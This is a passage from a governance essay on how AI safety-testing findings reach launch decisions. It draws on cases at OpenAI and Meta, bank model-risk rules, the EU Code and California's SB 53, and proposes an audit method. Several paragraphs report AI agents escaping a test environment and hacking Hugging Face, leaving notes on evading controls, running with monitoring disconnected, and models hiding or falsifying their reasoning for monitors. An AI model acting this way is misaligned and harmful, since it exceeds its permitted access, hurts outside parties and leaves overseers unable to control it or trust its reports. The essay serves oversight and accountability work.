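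The claim about months of testing is also weaker than it looks. The Post's article does not mention a longer plan that OpenAI abandoned. Lines's lawyers compare the week with more than six months of testing for GPT-4, an earlier model, but that is not evidence of what OpenAI had planned for GPT-4o. They also quote a tester who called the shortened testing "reckless" and a "recipe for disaster", but the quotation comes from an April 2025 Financial Times article, and Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* makes clear that the tester meant o3, a later model.

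According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times found that testers had only days to evaluate o3 and that people involved complained of too few resources. That was nine months after Held promised more time. Faster tools can shorten testing without making it worse, but these testers described their work as less thorough.

OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in earlier lawsuits on similar issues, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The Post reports that in April 2024, company leaders agreed on a "fallback plan" to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests found anything alarming. This plan is OpenAI's best answer to the charge that it had already made up its mind. The team also rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at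 a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

This kind of fallback makes bad news easier to report, because a tester who raises an alarm changes which version the company releases without cancelling the launch. In the reporting model, it lowers c, the tester's personal cost of speaking up. But it doesn't help with faults that the earlier version shares or that take longer than a week to find. It also doesn't give the Safety Advisory Group more time to analyse the results, and the team had warned the group that it would have little.

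Nobody has shown that testing for only a week caused OpenAI to miss a catastrophic risk, and the employees who complained had expected the model to pass. The lawsuits link the haste to a different harm, alleging that the chatbot encouraged people's delusions or suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's week of tests covered weapons and cyberattacks, so six months of the same tests might not have revealed that danger either. Testers would have needed instructions to look for it as well as more time.

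The Florida Attorney General also alleges that Altman assured OpenAI board members in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved many features of the forthcoming GPT-4. When the board asked for proof, it allegedly learned that the panel had not approved some of them. Lines's lawyers cite testimony from a 2026 trial in which Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had lied to her about a model's safety review. Another witness, former director Helen Toner, said Altman had decided to launch GPT-4 Turbo without a review by the company's Deployment Safety Board.

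Altman has described himself as "an honest and trustworthy business person", and Toner was on the board that dismissed him in 2023, so neither is a neutral source. Testimony under oath still deserves more weight than an unsourced line in a complaint. If the account of the 2022 meeting is right, the board found the problem by asking to see the approvals. Directors who accept a verbal assurance cannot tell whether a review was completed.

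### Suppressed research at Meta

In September 2025, two current and two former employees of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave the US Congress internal documents about the company's virtual-reality headsets. They alleged that Meta had suppressed research on dangers to children, and that its lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked such research since a leak in 2021.

The researcher Jason Sattizahn described an interview with a family in Germany in which a teenage boy said that adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten, in virtual reality. According to Sattizahn, a manager ordered the team to delete the recording and all written records of the boy's account. The Washington Post found that Meta's internal report on the research mentioned German families' fear of such approaches but left out what the boy had said. Anyone who relied on the report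 would have learned that parents were worried, which is much easier to set aside than a reported incident involving a child.

Meta denied suppressing research. It said that the employees had stitched a few examples together to fit a false narrative, and that since 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual-reality division on subjects including young people's safety. These approvals are some evidence that Meta did not stop the research altogether, but they do not show whether lawyers changed what the studies reported. Meta also said privacy rules require companies to delete information about children under 13 if they collected it without a parent's consent. That could justify deleting the recording, but the team could presumably have reported the incident without identifying the family.

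No court ruling has settled it either. In August 2026, Meta and state attorneys general reached what Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, call a landmark settlement over teenagers' use of social media. A settlement usually ends a dispute without establishing whose account was true. Two months later, eight states sued OpenAI, making many similar claims, including that it had hurried from one release to the next without enough safety testing.

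Lawyers can have legitimate reasons to edit research. They have to protect the people whom researchers interview, and they may reasonably object to a sentence that claims more than the evidence supports. But they also have to protect the company in court, where an accurate finding can do more damage than an exaggerated one. If they edit the only copy of a report, nobody can later tell which of these reasons led to a change.

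### How OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack

The testing process can itself fail, and the organisation then has to notice and report the failure like any other finding. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reports that an agent tried to leave the test environment around 9 July and that the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to the FBI, according to a letter to Altman from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues.

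OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company told the public on Tuesday 21 July (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). It therefore disclosed the attack within days of learning about it, and most of the delay came before anyone at the company realised what its agents had done.

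OpenAI had a warning before agents attacked Hugging Face. In early July, the agents overloaded an internal software store and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) describes how OpenAI investigated and found that the agents had compromised the store. The attack on Hugging Face came only a few days later. Either the finding did not reach the people running the tests in time, or they did not consider it serious enough to stop the tests.

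The attorneys general, relying on press reports, also mention other signs: notes an agent had left with instructions for escaping OpenAI's controls, and earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. They cite people familiar with the company's methods who said that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from many fast evaluations running at once. Staff can miss a warning in that much data even if no one tries to hide it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* found that safeguards the company uses on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe, so OpenAI could have noticed sooner with tools it already had.

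OpenAI's technical report came out on 26 August, five weeks after the public disclosure, and includes a plan to centralise and strengthen the company's response to incidents. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis the same day. Fortune notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Those dates cover the attack but leave out the following days, when OpenAI still had not noticed it. Readers have to rely on OpenAI's own report for that period.

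The number of incidents is also in dispute. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of refusing to provide details. Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

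Different definitions could partly explain the gap between 27 and 80, although it looks like concealment. An agent that briefly reaches a forbidden website and one that attacks another company might both count as a loss of control. Without a list of the incidents, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI left out trivial cases or serious ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that AI companies keep systematic logs of such incidents and investigate the worst of them, ideally with independent researchers. Logging incidents as they happen would also make it harder to choose a convenient definition afterwards.

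### Staff concern about unreleased models

In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to control, and some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for their human monitors.

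Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security.

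Unlike in the case of the GPT-4o update, these employees were talking about decisions that their companies had not yet made. Their leaders had also heard at least the general warning. Altman had publicly praised a proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's head of alignment research had written that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. Mills's sources support a narrower worry, that executives who know about a risk in general may still underestimate it when deciding about a particular model.

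Some people at the companies favor keeping the strongest models for internal use. That would protect the public from misuse, but it could also mean that a model never gets the review that a public release would trigger. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and the Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model. A company therefore needs a launch decision for internal use as well, and whoever makes it needs to have the test results.

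### Why the cases can't show how common this is

These cases all became public because employees leaked information, a victim or a state sued, or a company had to explain a visible failure. They are good evidence that findings can get lost, and for the April 2025 update that evidence came from the company itself. But because such disclosures are unusual, the cases are poor evidence of how often findings get lost.

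The number of publicly known cases doesn't show how often AI companies lose serious findings before launch decisions, unless we also know what share of those losses becomes public. Suppose companies make 1,000 launch decisions. If they lose a serious finding before 50 of them and one in ten losses becomes public, the public learns of five cases. The public also learns of five if companies lose a serious finding before 500 of the decisions but only one loss in 100 becomes public.

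Successes are even harder to see, because when a tester's report persuades a company to delay a model or remove a feature, there is usually no victim to sue and no angry employee to call a reporter. OpenAI's statement that it held back some GPT-4o features in 2024 may describe such a success, but the public knows about it only because the company was defending itself. The known cases also come disproportionately from OpenAI. This may be because of its conduct, or because it is famous, has many former employees and went through a trial in which its executives had to testify.

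Lawsuits and investigations can improve the evidence by forcing companies to hand over documents. In June 2026, as part of an investigation by several states, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena that covers its internal policies on safety testing before release. OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to The Next Web (2026). Such documents may reveal what happened before particular launches, but investigators choose those launches because they already suspect a problem. To estimate how often findings get lost, someone would have to pick launches at random, including uneventful ones, and compare what the testers first wrote with what the decision-makers saw.

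## Rules that give testers independence, authority and protection

A hospital that wants to hear about the doubled dose of blood thinner can reduce what a tester loses by reporting it, instead of relying on the tester's courage. In the first example of the reporting model, the tester kept quiet because c, the tester's personal loss from speaking up, was 10 and the reasons to report added up to only 7.

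Suppose c, what a tester stands to lose by reporting a fault, is 10, made up of 4 for a lost launch bonus, 3 for a bad review from the product manager, 2 for the risk of dismissal and 1 for a ruined weekend. If the hospital takes testers out of the bonus scheme, c falls to 6 and the tester reports the fault. Moving the tester out of the product manager's team instead lowers c to 7, which is just low enough. A promise not to dismiss anyone for reporting lowers c only to 8, which is still too high. A hospital that adopts only a whistleblower policy may therefore receive no more reports than before.

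### How each protection works

NIST suggests that testers report to someone outside the team whose work they test. The product manager then no longer writes their reviews or decides which of them to promote. But testing and product usually still share a boss higher up. If the heads of both report to a chief executive who has already announced a launch date, the pressure shifts from the testers to the head of testing.

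The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Sound Incentive Compensation Policies*, written after the financial crisis that began in 2007, advises banks not to base the bonuses of risk and control staff "substantially on the financial performance of the business units that they review", but mainly on how well those staff do their own job. US bank regulators worry less about bonuses that depend on the whole bank's profit, because most employees can hardly affect it.

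That reasoning suits a large bank better than an AI company whose value depends on a few models. A tester with shares worth $400,000 gains $20,000 if a launch raises the share price by 5 per cent. The company can't easily refuse its testers the shares it gives everyone else, because it has to attract good testers. Banks sometimes delay part of a bonus and reduce it if losses appear, a method the regulators recommend for people who take risks. An AI company could likewise hold back a tester's bonus until the system had been in use for a year, though this would do little about faults that nobody traces to the system.

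Guaranteed time and money lower k, the cost of searching for faults, and testers who have them don't need to choose between finishing on time and looking carefully. Anthropic (2026) admits in the history of its safety policy that it once finished a set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline because its staff were still improving their elicitation. Some evaluations had also lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. The company then extended the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". A longer interval gives testers more time but also gives a model longer to improve between tests. A minimum number of days for each test would protect testers without that drawback.

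The power to stop a release helps testers who keep quiet because they expect to be ignored. It can also expose them to pressure, because a product manager who can't overrule a warning has more reason to push the tester not to write it. Testers face less pressure if they can only delay the launch until a named executive answers their objection in writing. The executive still makes the decision and is held responsible if it goes wrong.

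A right to record dissent changes the executive's incentives more than the tester's. An executive who launches a system over a signed objection faces a higher q, because anyone who investigates later will find the objection in the file. The rule works only if the objection stays in the file in the tester's own words. Company lawyers may dislike it, since the objection could help someone sue the company.

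Protection from retaliation lowers c, but retaliation is hard to prove. An employer can blame a dismissal on poor performance, or give the next interesting project to someone else. A policy that forbids retaliation will not much reassure a tester who has seen it happen to a colleague.

### Effective challenge in banking

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to, what a bond is worth and how much capital they need. The people who build a model, or profit from using it, are poorly placed to criticise it. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, therefore calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on "incentives, competence, and influence".

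A bank's review team needs the skill to notice flaws, the willingness to report them and the influence to get them fixed, because strength in one cannot make up for a lack of another. Suppose a team notices 80 per cent of a model's serious flaws, reports 90 per cent of those, and persuades the bank to fix 10 per cent of what it reports. The bank then fixes about 7 per cent of the serious flaws (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1). Noticing every flaw would raise that figure only to 9 per cent, while persuading the bank to fix 20 per cent of reported flaws would raise it to about 14 per cent.

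The full text appears in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), a version that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank regulator, adopted in 2017. The regulators wanted validators, the staff who check models, to have no stake in whether a model passes. They also wanted banks to tie validators' pay and performance reviews to how well, critically and impartially they checked models. To have influence, validators needed explicit authority to challenge developers and take their findings higher up, and a boss with enough standing to get problems fixed. The regulators also wanted risk-control staff to have the authority to restrict a model's use.

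The regulators also suggested checking whether validators had influence in practice by looking for cases in which their work had led the bank to change a model. They were wary of relying on a model's users for criticism, because users are less likely to question a result that benefits them.

Internal auditors were to check whether the validators had "the right incentives to discover and report deficiencies". NIST later suggested a similar check for AI, but it covers only finding deficiencies, not reporting them, and it isn't assigned to a particular group of people.

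### What the regulators changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026, the regulators replaced this guidance with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 26-2. Effective challenge now requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get a model changed. Incentives are no longer on the list and appear only in brackets, where misaligned incentives between developers and validators are given as an example of a conflict of interest.

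Independence does not cover everything that incentives did. A validator in a separate department may still have a bonus that depends on how many models the department approves. The 2011 text gave examiners a reason to look at that bonus, but an examiner working from the new text could be satisfied with the separate department.

The regulators now say that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) calls this a notable shift from the earlier detail on reporting lines, pay and authority to challenge developers. It says the change responded to complaints from banks, which had spent heavily on complying with the old guidance and thought supervisors were applying it more rigidly than intended, especially to small banks.

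Another change concerns models that a bank wants to use before anyone has validated them. The 2011 text allowed this when, for instance, there was too little data to validate the model beforehand. The 2026 text gives "an urgent business need" as its example. In both cases the bank should warn the people concerned and consider limits on the model's use. Unlike a shortage of data, which is a fact about the model, an urgent business need is something a product manager is likely to claim shortly before a launch.

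SR 26-2 has little force because the regulators say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. For example, it covers a bank's model for predicting loan defaults but not a generative customer chatbot.

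The regulators called these kinds of AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and left the controls to each bank's own risk management. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency said the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI. The bulletin lists the 2011 guidance as withdrawn, but not the guidance on pay. NIST's Playbook cites the Federal Reserve's guidance on models beside its own incentive check, so it refers readers to rules that no longer apply.

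### Separate or embedded testers

The two versions of the guidance reflect a disagreement about how far testers should be from the people whose work they test. Testers inside a product team know which parts of the system the engineers patched in a hurry. They can also report a fault well before launch, when it is quicker to fix. Reporting early is less risky for the tester because it threatens nobody's deadline. Testers in a separate department have less to fear from the engineers, but may depend on them for information and may see the system only when it is nearly finished.

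The choice between an embedded tester and a separate one depends on how many serious faults each finds and what share of those each reports. Suppose an embedded tester finds 80 per cent of the serious faults and reports half of those, while a separate tester finds 50 per cent and reports 90 per cent of those. The medical director hears of 40 per cent of the faults from the embedded tester and 45 per cent from the separate one. If the hospital gives the embedded tester a safe way to report without going through the product team, and that tester now reports 75 per cent of the faults found, the director hears of 60 per cent.

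Supporters of the 2026 wording could also point to the credit rating agency that ignored its separate surveillance team's estimates, which were better than the ratings team's. A bank can have a validation department that is independent on the organisation chart and still approve bad models. Even the 2011 text said that independence was "not an end in itself" and that banks should judge it by actions and outcomes.

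But structure is much easier to check than rigour. An examiner can find out who writes a validator's performance review by reading a few documents, whereas judging the quality of the validator's work requires repeating some of it. A bank that wants to use a model quickly will also find it easy to believe that its own review was rigorous. Without some independent measurement, the 2026 wording leaves banks to judge the rigour of reviews that their own incentives may distort.

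The 2011 text set out a workable compromise in which developers and users could do the parts of validation they were best placed to do, but an independent party had to review that work critically and add its own checks. Experiments by Moore and colleagues support this arrangement. People who advised one side leaned towards it even when they were paid a flat fee. An embedded tester could likewise sincerely come to see a fault as harmless. A safe route to the director would not help with such faults, so someone outside the team has to look at them.

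Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to combine the two arrangements by placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and giving them access like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

### Three lines and internal audit

Organizations often divide risk management among three groups, called the three lines. The people who build or run a system form the first line and are responsible for its risks. Risk staff form the second, setting limits and challenging the first line's work. Internal auditors form the third. They check whether the other two are doing their jobs, and they report to the board instead of to the managers they check.

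In the hospital, the team that installs the assistant would be the first line and a clinical safety officer the second. The internal auditor would find out why the safety officer accepted 500, whether the medical director saw the result for patients on blood thinners, and who decides the safety officer's pay, but would not run the 3,000 summaries again. The 2011 bank guidance similarly said that auditors should not duplicate the validators' work, and that auditors who had done some validation should not assess the overall system, since they would be checking their own work.

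Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, argued for the third line in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). Schuett expected internal auditors to notice risk practices that did not work and to give directors a more accurate picture of the company's risks. They could also receive whistleblower reports. OpenAI's directors allegedly learned of the missing safety approvals for GPT-4 only because they asked for proof. An internal auditor would routinely ask for such proof.

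Schuett concedes that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors can recognise bad practice. The last condition is hard to meet at an AI company, where few people outside the technical teams could tell weak elicitation from strong. Auditors with that skill probably came from those teams and may hope to return to them. Schuett also bases the argument on what other industries consider good practice, not on a measured effect at AI companies.

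Six large US companies accepted something similar in principle on 29 September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the accord's four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, so a company that ignored a layer would face embarrassment but no penalty under the accord itself.

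### European and Californian rules

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks those models pose, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) describes one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the Act applies whether or not a company signs.

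A company that signs the Code's safety and security chapter agrees to divide responsibility much as in the three lines model. Managers own the risks that their work creates, a senior executive monitors how the company handles them, and an internal audit function or its equivalent reports on whether the process works. A supervisory body such as the board oversees this work. The Code's clearest rule on separation is that the executive who monitors the risks may not also run research or product development.

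Signatories also agree to provide enough staff, money, information and computing power, and in many cases to bring in outside evaluators. The Code gives 20 working days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations, about four times as long as OpenAI spent testing GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in 2024.

The Code's provisions on risk culture cover incentives and independence that encourage unbiased assessment, freedom to challenge decisions, and surveys of whether staff feel able to raise concerns. They also cover retaliation against staff who take concerns to the authorities. But the Code has no specific rule on bonuses or shares, so a company could write a policy on incentives without changing who gains from a launch.

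California's SB 53 applies most of its duties to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The safety frameworks these companies publish must describe how they govern their own risk work, even if those arrangements are weak. The law does not require them to separate testers from developers, give testers a minimum amount of time or let testers stop a release.

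SB 53's whistleblower rules are much more specific. Large developers must give safety staff an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company and send whoever made the report monthly updates on the investigation. They must also share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. This partly solves the problem of proof, because an employer can no longer win just by offering another plausible reason.

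The protection is narrow, though. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a contractor hired for red teaming may not qualify. The report must concern a violation of the law or a specific danger of catastrophe, which SB 53 defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law would probably not protect a tester who reported only a vague sense that a model had become too flattering. A tester who reported that the company had skipped a test its published framework required would have a much stronger case.

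A company has a reason to keep its framework vague, because California can enforce any precise promise it makes about testing, and employees can safely report the company for breaking that promise.

### What AI companies promise

GovAI notes that company frameworks came before these laws and served as a foundation for them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains detailed promises about who decides and who can object. The 8 July version was still current on Anthropic's website on 2 December.

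Anthropic's experts write a regular risk report and collect criticism of it from colleagues. The report and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Together they decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then send both documents to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted report.

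Sending the criticism with the report makes it harder for a manager to remove an objection, but the board normally receives both only after the decision. The board and the trust must approve the report beforehand only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks from competitors' systems. Anthropic issues the risk reports every three to six months, not with each model, although it promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

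The Responsible Scaling Officer has a lot of power for one employee. The officer approves releases, oversees the resources for safety work, interprets the policy and receives complaints that someone has broken it. In a three-lines arrangement, different people would do some of these jobs. Anthropic reduces the conflict of interest by letting staff complain to other people, including an executive who does not report to the officer, and a board member if the complaint is about the officer. It promises to protect people who complain, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. Since early 2026, employees have also been able to ask informally whether something might break the policy, which is easier for them than making an accusation.

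Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers procedures, not outcomes. A reviewer could confirm that criticism of a risk report reached the board without judging whether the critics were right.

A company's leaders can stop a release. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026, so that safety and security measures could keep up. A chief executive who announces a pause may also be able to end it, so the pause gives testers less assurance than a veto of their own would.

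OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) leaves the decision to the company's leadership, which hears recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group. A board committee can reverse the decision. Employees who think the company has broken the framework can complain under a separate policy on raising concerns. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) requires a governance body to accept a written safety argument before the general release of a model that has reached a dangerous level of ability. It does not give testers a route to that body or address retaliation against them.

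The table compares these rules. "Promised" means a company has accepted the rule voluntarily, and "absent" means the document does not give testers the protection, though other laws may.

| Protection | EU Code | SB 53 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reporting line | Promised for the executive who monitors risk | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
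| Pay not tied to launch | Promised only as incentives for unbiased assessment | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Guaranteed time and budget | Promised, with 20 working days as an example | Absent | Promised as "sufficient resources", with no minimum | Absent | Absent |
| Power to stop a release | Absent for testers | Absent | Promised to the Responsible Scaling Officer, together with the chief executive | Absent for testers; a board committee can reverse decisions | Absent for testers; a governance body must approve |
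| Right to record dissent | Promised as freedom to challenge decisions | Absent | Promised as written feedback that goes to the board | Absent | Absent |
| Protection from retaliation | Promised | Binding for safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or violations | Promised | Promised through a separate policy | Absent |

A promise in the table can become binding if a company includes it in the framework that SB 53 requires. But Anthropic says it meets the law's requirements through separate documents, so California may not be able to enforce everything in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic can also change the policy with its board's approval after consulting the trust, and it issued five versions between February and July 2026.

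Pay has the weakest protection in the table, although a lost bonus was the largest part of the hospital tester's c. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company but has no such rule for the employees who write the risk reports.

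## Auditing a testing process through records, pay and interviews

A company can formally assign its testers new supervisors but change very little in practice. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing reorganised the management of the engineers who certify its aircraft on the government's behalf. An expert panel reported in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024) that some of these engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The panel based its findings on more than 4,000 pages of documents, seven staff surveys and interviews with more than 250 people.

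An organisation can use the same mix of evidence to examine its own AI testing on a smaller scale. There seems to be no published trial of the whole procedure at an AI company, though researchers have studied several of its parts in hospitals, factories and laboratories.

### Set the question, the criteria and the auditor

The board and the auditor should agree on what question the audit will answer before it starts. For the company that makes the hospital's assistant, the question could be whether, over the past two years, the people who tested its releases had good reason to look for serious risks and report them, and whether reports of those risks reached the person who made the launch decision in time to affect it.

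They also need criteria that a release can clearly fail. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* warns that a review of vague commitments can become a box-ticking exercise, so *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that reviewers point out any commitment too loose to check. "Our testers are independent" is too loose. Suppose the company's board adopts these four criteria instead:

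- At least 90 per cent of serious findings reach the decision-maker before launch with their severity intact.
- Nobody changes a limit or narrows a test after seeing the results, unless someone outside the product team accepts a written reason.
- Testers get at least 80 per cent of the time they ask for.
- Nobody who can influence a test or its report loses pay or prospects when a launch slips.

The board chooses the percentages, and should do so before it sees any results. Even one lost finding could kill a patient, so the auditor describes each loss as well as counting the total.

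The auditor must not report to the head of testing or the head of product. An internal auditor is the obvious candidate, provided the board sets the auditor's pay and only the board can dismiss them. At Boeing, managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline could end up investigating their own staff's safety reports, and the panel found that this made some employees hesitate to report. The auditor will probably need an engineer from an unrelated product to help tell serious faults from trivial ones.

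Deadlines can harm audits too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, notes that a hard end date may discourage evaluators from pursuing unexpected findings. An auditor can avoid this by finishing once every launch in the sample has a complete history, subject to a maximum length.

### Map who gains from a launch

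The auditor next lists everyone who can influence a test, including contractors, lawyers who edit reports and the person who writes the slides. For each one, the auditor records who hires them, pays them, promotes them and sets their schedule, and what they lose if a launch slips. Part of the map for the invented company might look like this:

| Person | What they can influence | Who decides their pay and promotion | Loss if the launch slips by a month |
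|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | Effort, wording of findings | Head of testing | $3,000 bonus |
| Head of testing | Number of cases, days per test | Chief product officer | $10,000 bonus |
| Product manager | Launch date, slides for the final meeting | Chief product officer | $25,000 bonus |
| Company lawyer | Wording of the final report | Head of legal | Nothing direct |
| Chief product officer | Safety limits, launch decision | Chief executive | $60,000 bonus and a public promise to customers |

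The testers are less independent than they look. Their manager decides their pay, but that manager works for the chief product officer, who has the most to lose from a delay. The slides for the final meeting come from a product manager with $25,000 at stake, so the auditor should compare them with the testers' reports.

The auditor can fill in most of the map from contracts, bonus plans and the organisation chart, then ask each person whether it is right. Boeing's engineers, for example, could have said who really supervised them. The map should also show who controls less formal rewards, such as interesting projects. Many people with bad incentives do honest work, so the map shows the auditor where to look but doesn't prove that anyone understated a risk.

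### Trace findings forward

The auditor draws a random sample from a list of past launches, so that uneventful launches are as likely to be chosen as those that went wrong. The list should come from the deployment system, because a product team might omit an awkward launch. It should include releases for internal use.

Suppose the company made 40 launch decisions in two years and the auditor draws 12 at random. If a serious finding was lost in four of the 40, the sample would miss all four about 22 per cent of the time, so a clean sample is encouraging but not conclusive. The auditor can add launches that look suspicious but should report them separately, because including them would distort the estimate.

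For each launch, the auditor starts with the raw test logs and works forward to the document the decision-maker saw. Working backwards from that document would show whether the logs support each statement in it, but wouldn't reveal what it leaves out.

Charnock and colleagues list records that an evaluator could ask for, including test transcripts, elicitation logs, incident reports, launch decision records and board minutes. The auditor also needs earlier drafts and the editing history of the slides. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) agree to keep descriptions of their model evaluations for at least ten years and to keep track of key decisions about systemic risk. They don't have to keep these records in one place, so collecting them may take a while.

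The auditor then does the following for each launch:

1. List the serious findings in the logs. "Serious" could mean any fault that might injure someone or break a release limit.
2. Remove those that the testers investigated and rejected for a written reason, such as an error in the answer key.
3. Follow the rest through the test report, the summary and the slides, and mark each one as intact, softened or missing.
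4. Compare the date of every change to a limit or to the scope of a test with the date when the results came in.
5. Compare the number of days the testers asked for with the number they got.

A finding is softened if the final paper mentions it but makes it sound less serious than an earlier version did. To limit the auditor's bias, two people who don't know which version came first can separately rate how serious each one makes the finding sound.

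The auditor should also ask the decision-maker what they knew, because they may not have seen a fault reported on page 140 of an appendix. If the logs for a launch no longer exist, the auditor records that as a failure, since otherwise deleting them would be the easiest way to pass.

### Read bonus plans, reviews and careers

An auditor has to calculate how much money each criterion in a bonus plan is worth, because a plan can mention safety often and pay very little for it. Boeing's 2023 notice to shareholders mentioned product safety repeatedly in its section on pay. The FAA's panel worked out that product safety accounted for only about 4 per cent of the 2022 annual incentive award, which would be about $20,000 of a $500,000 award.

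Tying a larger share of an executive's bonus to safety isn't always better. If the bonus depends on a low number of reported faults, the executive has a reason to discourage reports. The auditor should check how the company measures safety as well as how much of the bonus depends on it.

Performance reviews can reveal penalties that don't appear in any bonus plan. A manager might call a tester "negative" or "not commercially minded" a month after that tester delayed a launch. The auditor lists everyone who objected to a launch in the past three years and compares their later raises, promotions, projects and departures with those of similar colleagues. Reviews from before the objection are especially useful, because a tester who got poor reviews afterward may already have been getting them.

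Auditors have good reason to look at what happens to the careers of employees who raise concerns. According to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*, some Boeing employees told the expert panel that they hadn't received an expected raise after bringing up safety concerns. A review of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) heard from whistleblowers whose employers had disciplined them instead of dealing with the problem. The *F2SU Executive summary* accepts that some cases may have been fabricated, or raised to head off justified action against the employee, but concludes that this can't be true of them all.

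An auditor can seldom tell from promotion figures alone whether a company penalises testers who object. Suppose the company promoted one of eight testers who objected and nine of 24 who didn't, which is 12.5 per cent against 37.5 per cent. If objecting made no difference, there would still be about a 19 per cent chance that at most one objector was promoted. The auditor therefore has to read the eight objectors' files and interview them, including any who have left.

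### Interview people in private

The auditor, not management, should choose whom to interview. The list should include testers from the sampled launches, the product managers who prepared the slides, the decision-makers, and some former employees and contractors. Interviews should take place where colleagues won't notice who attends.

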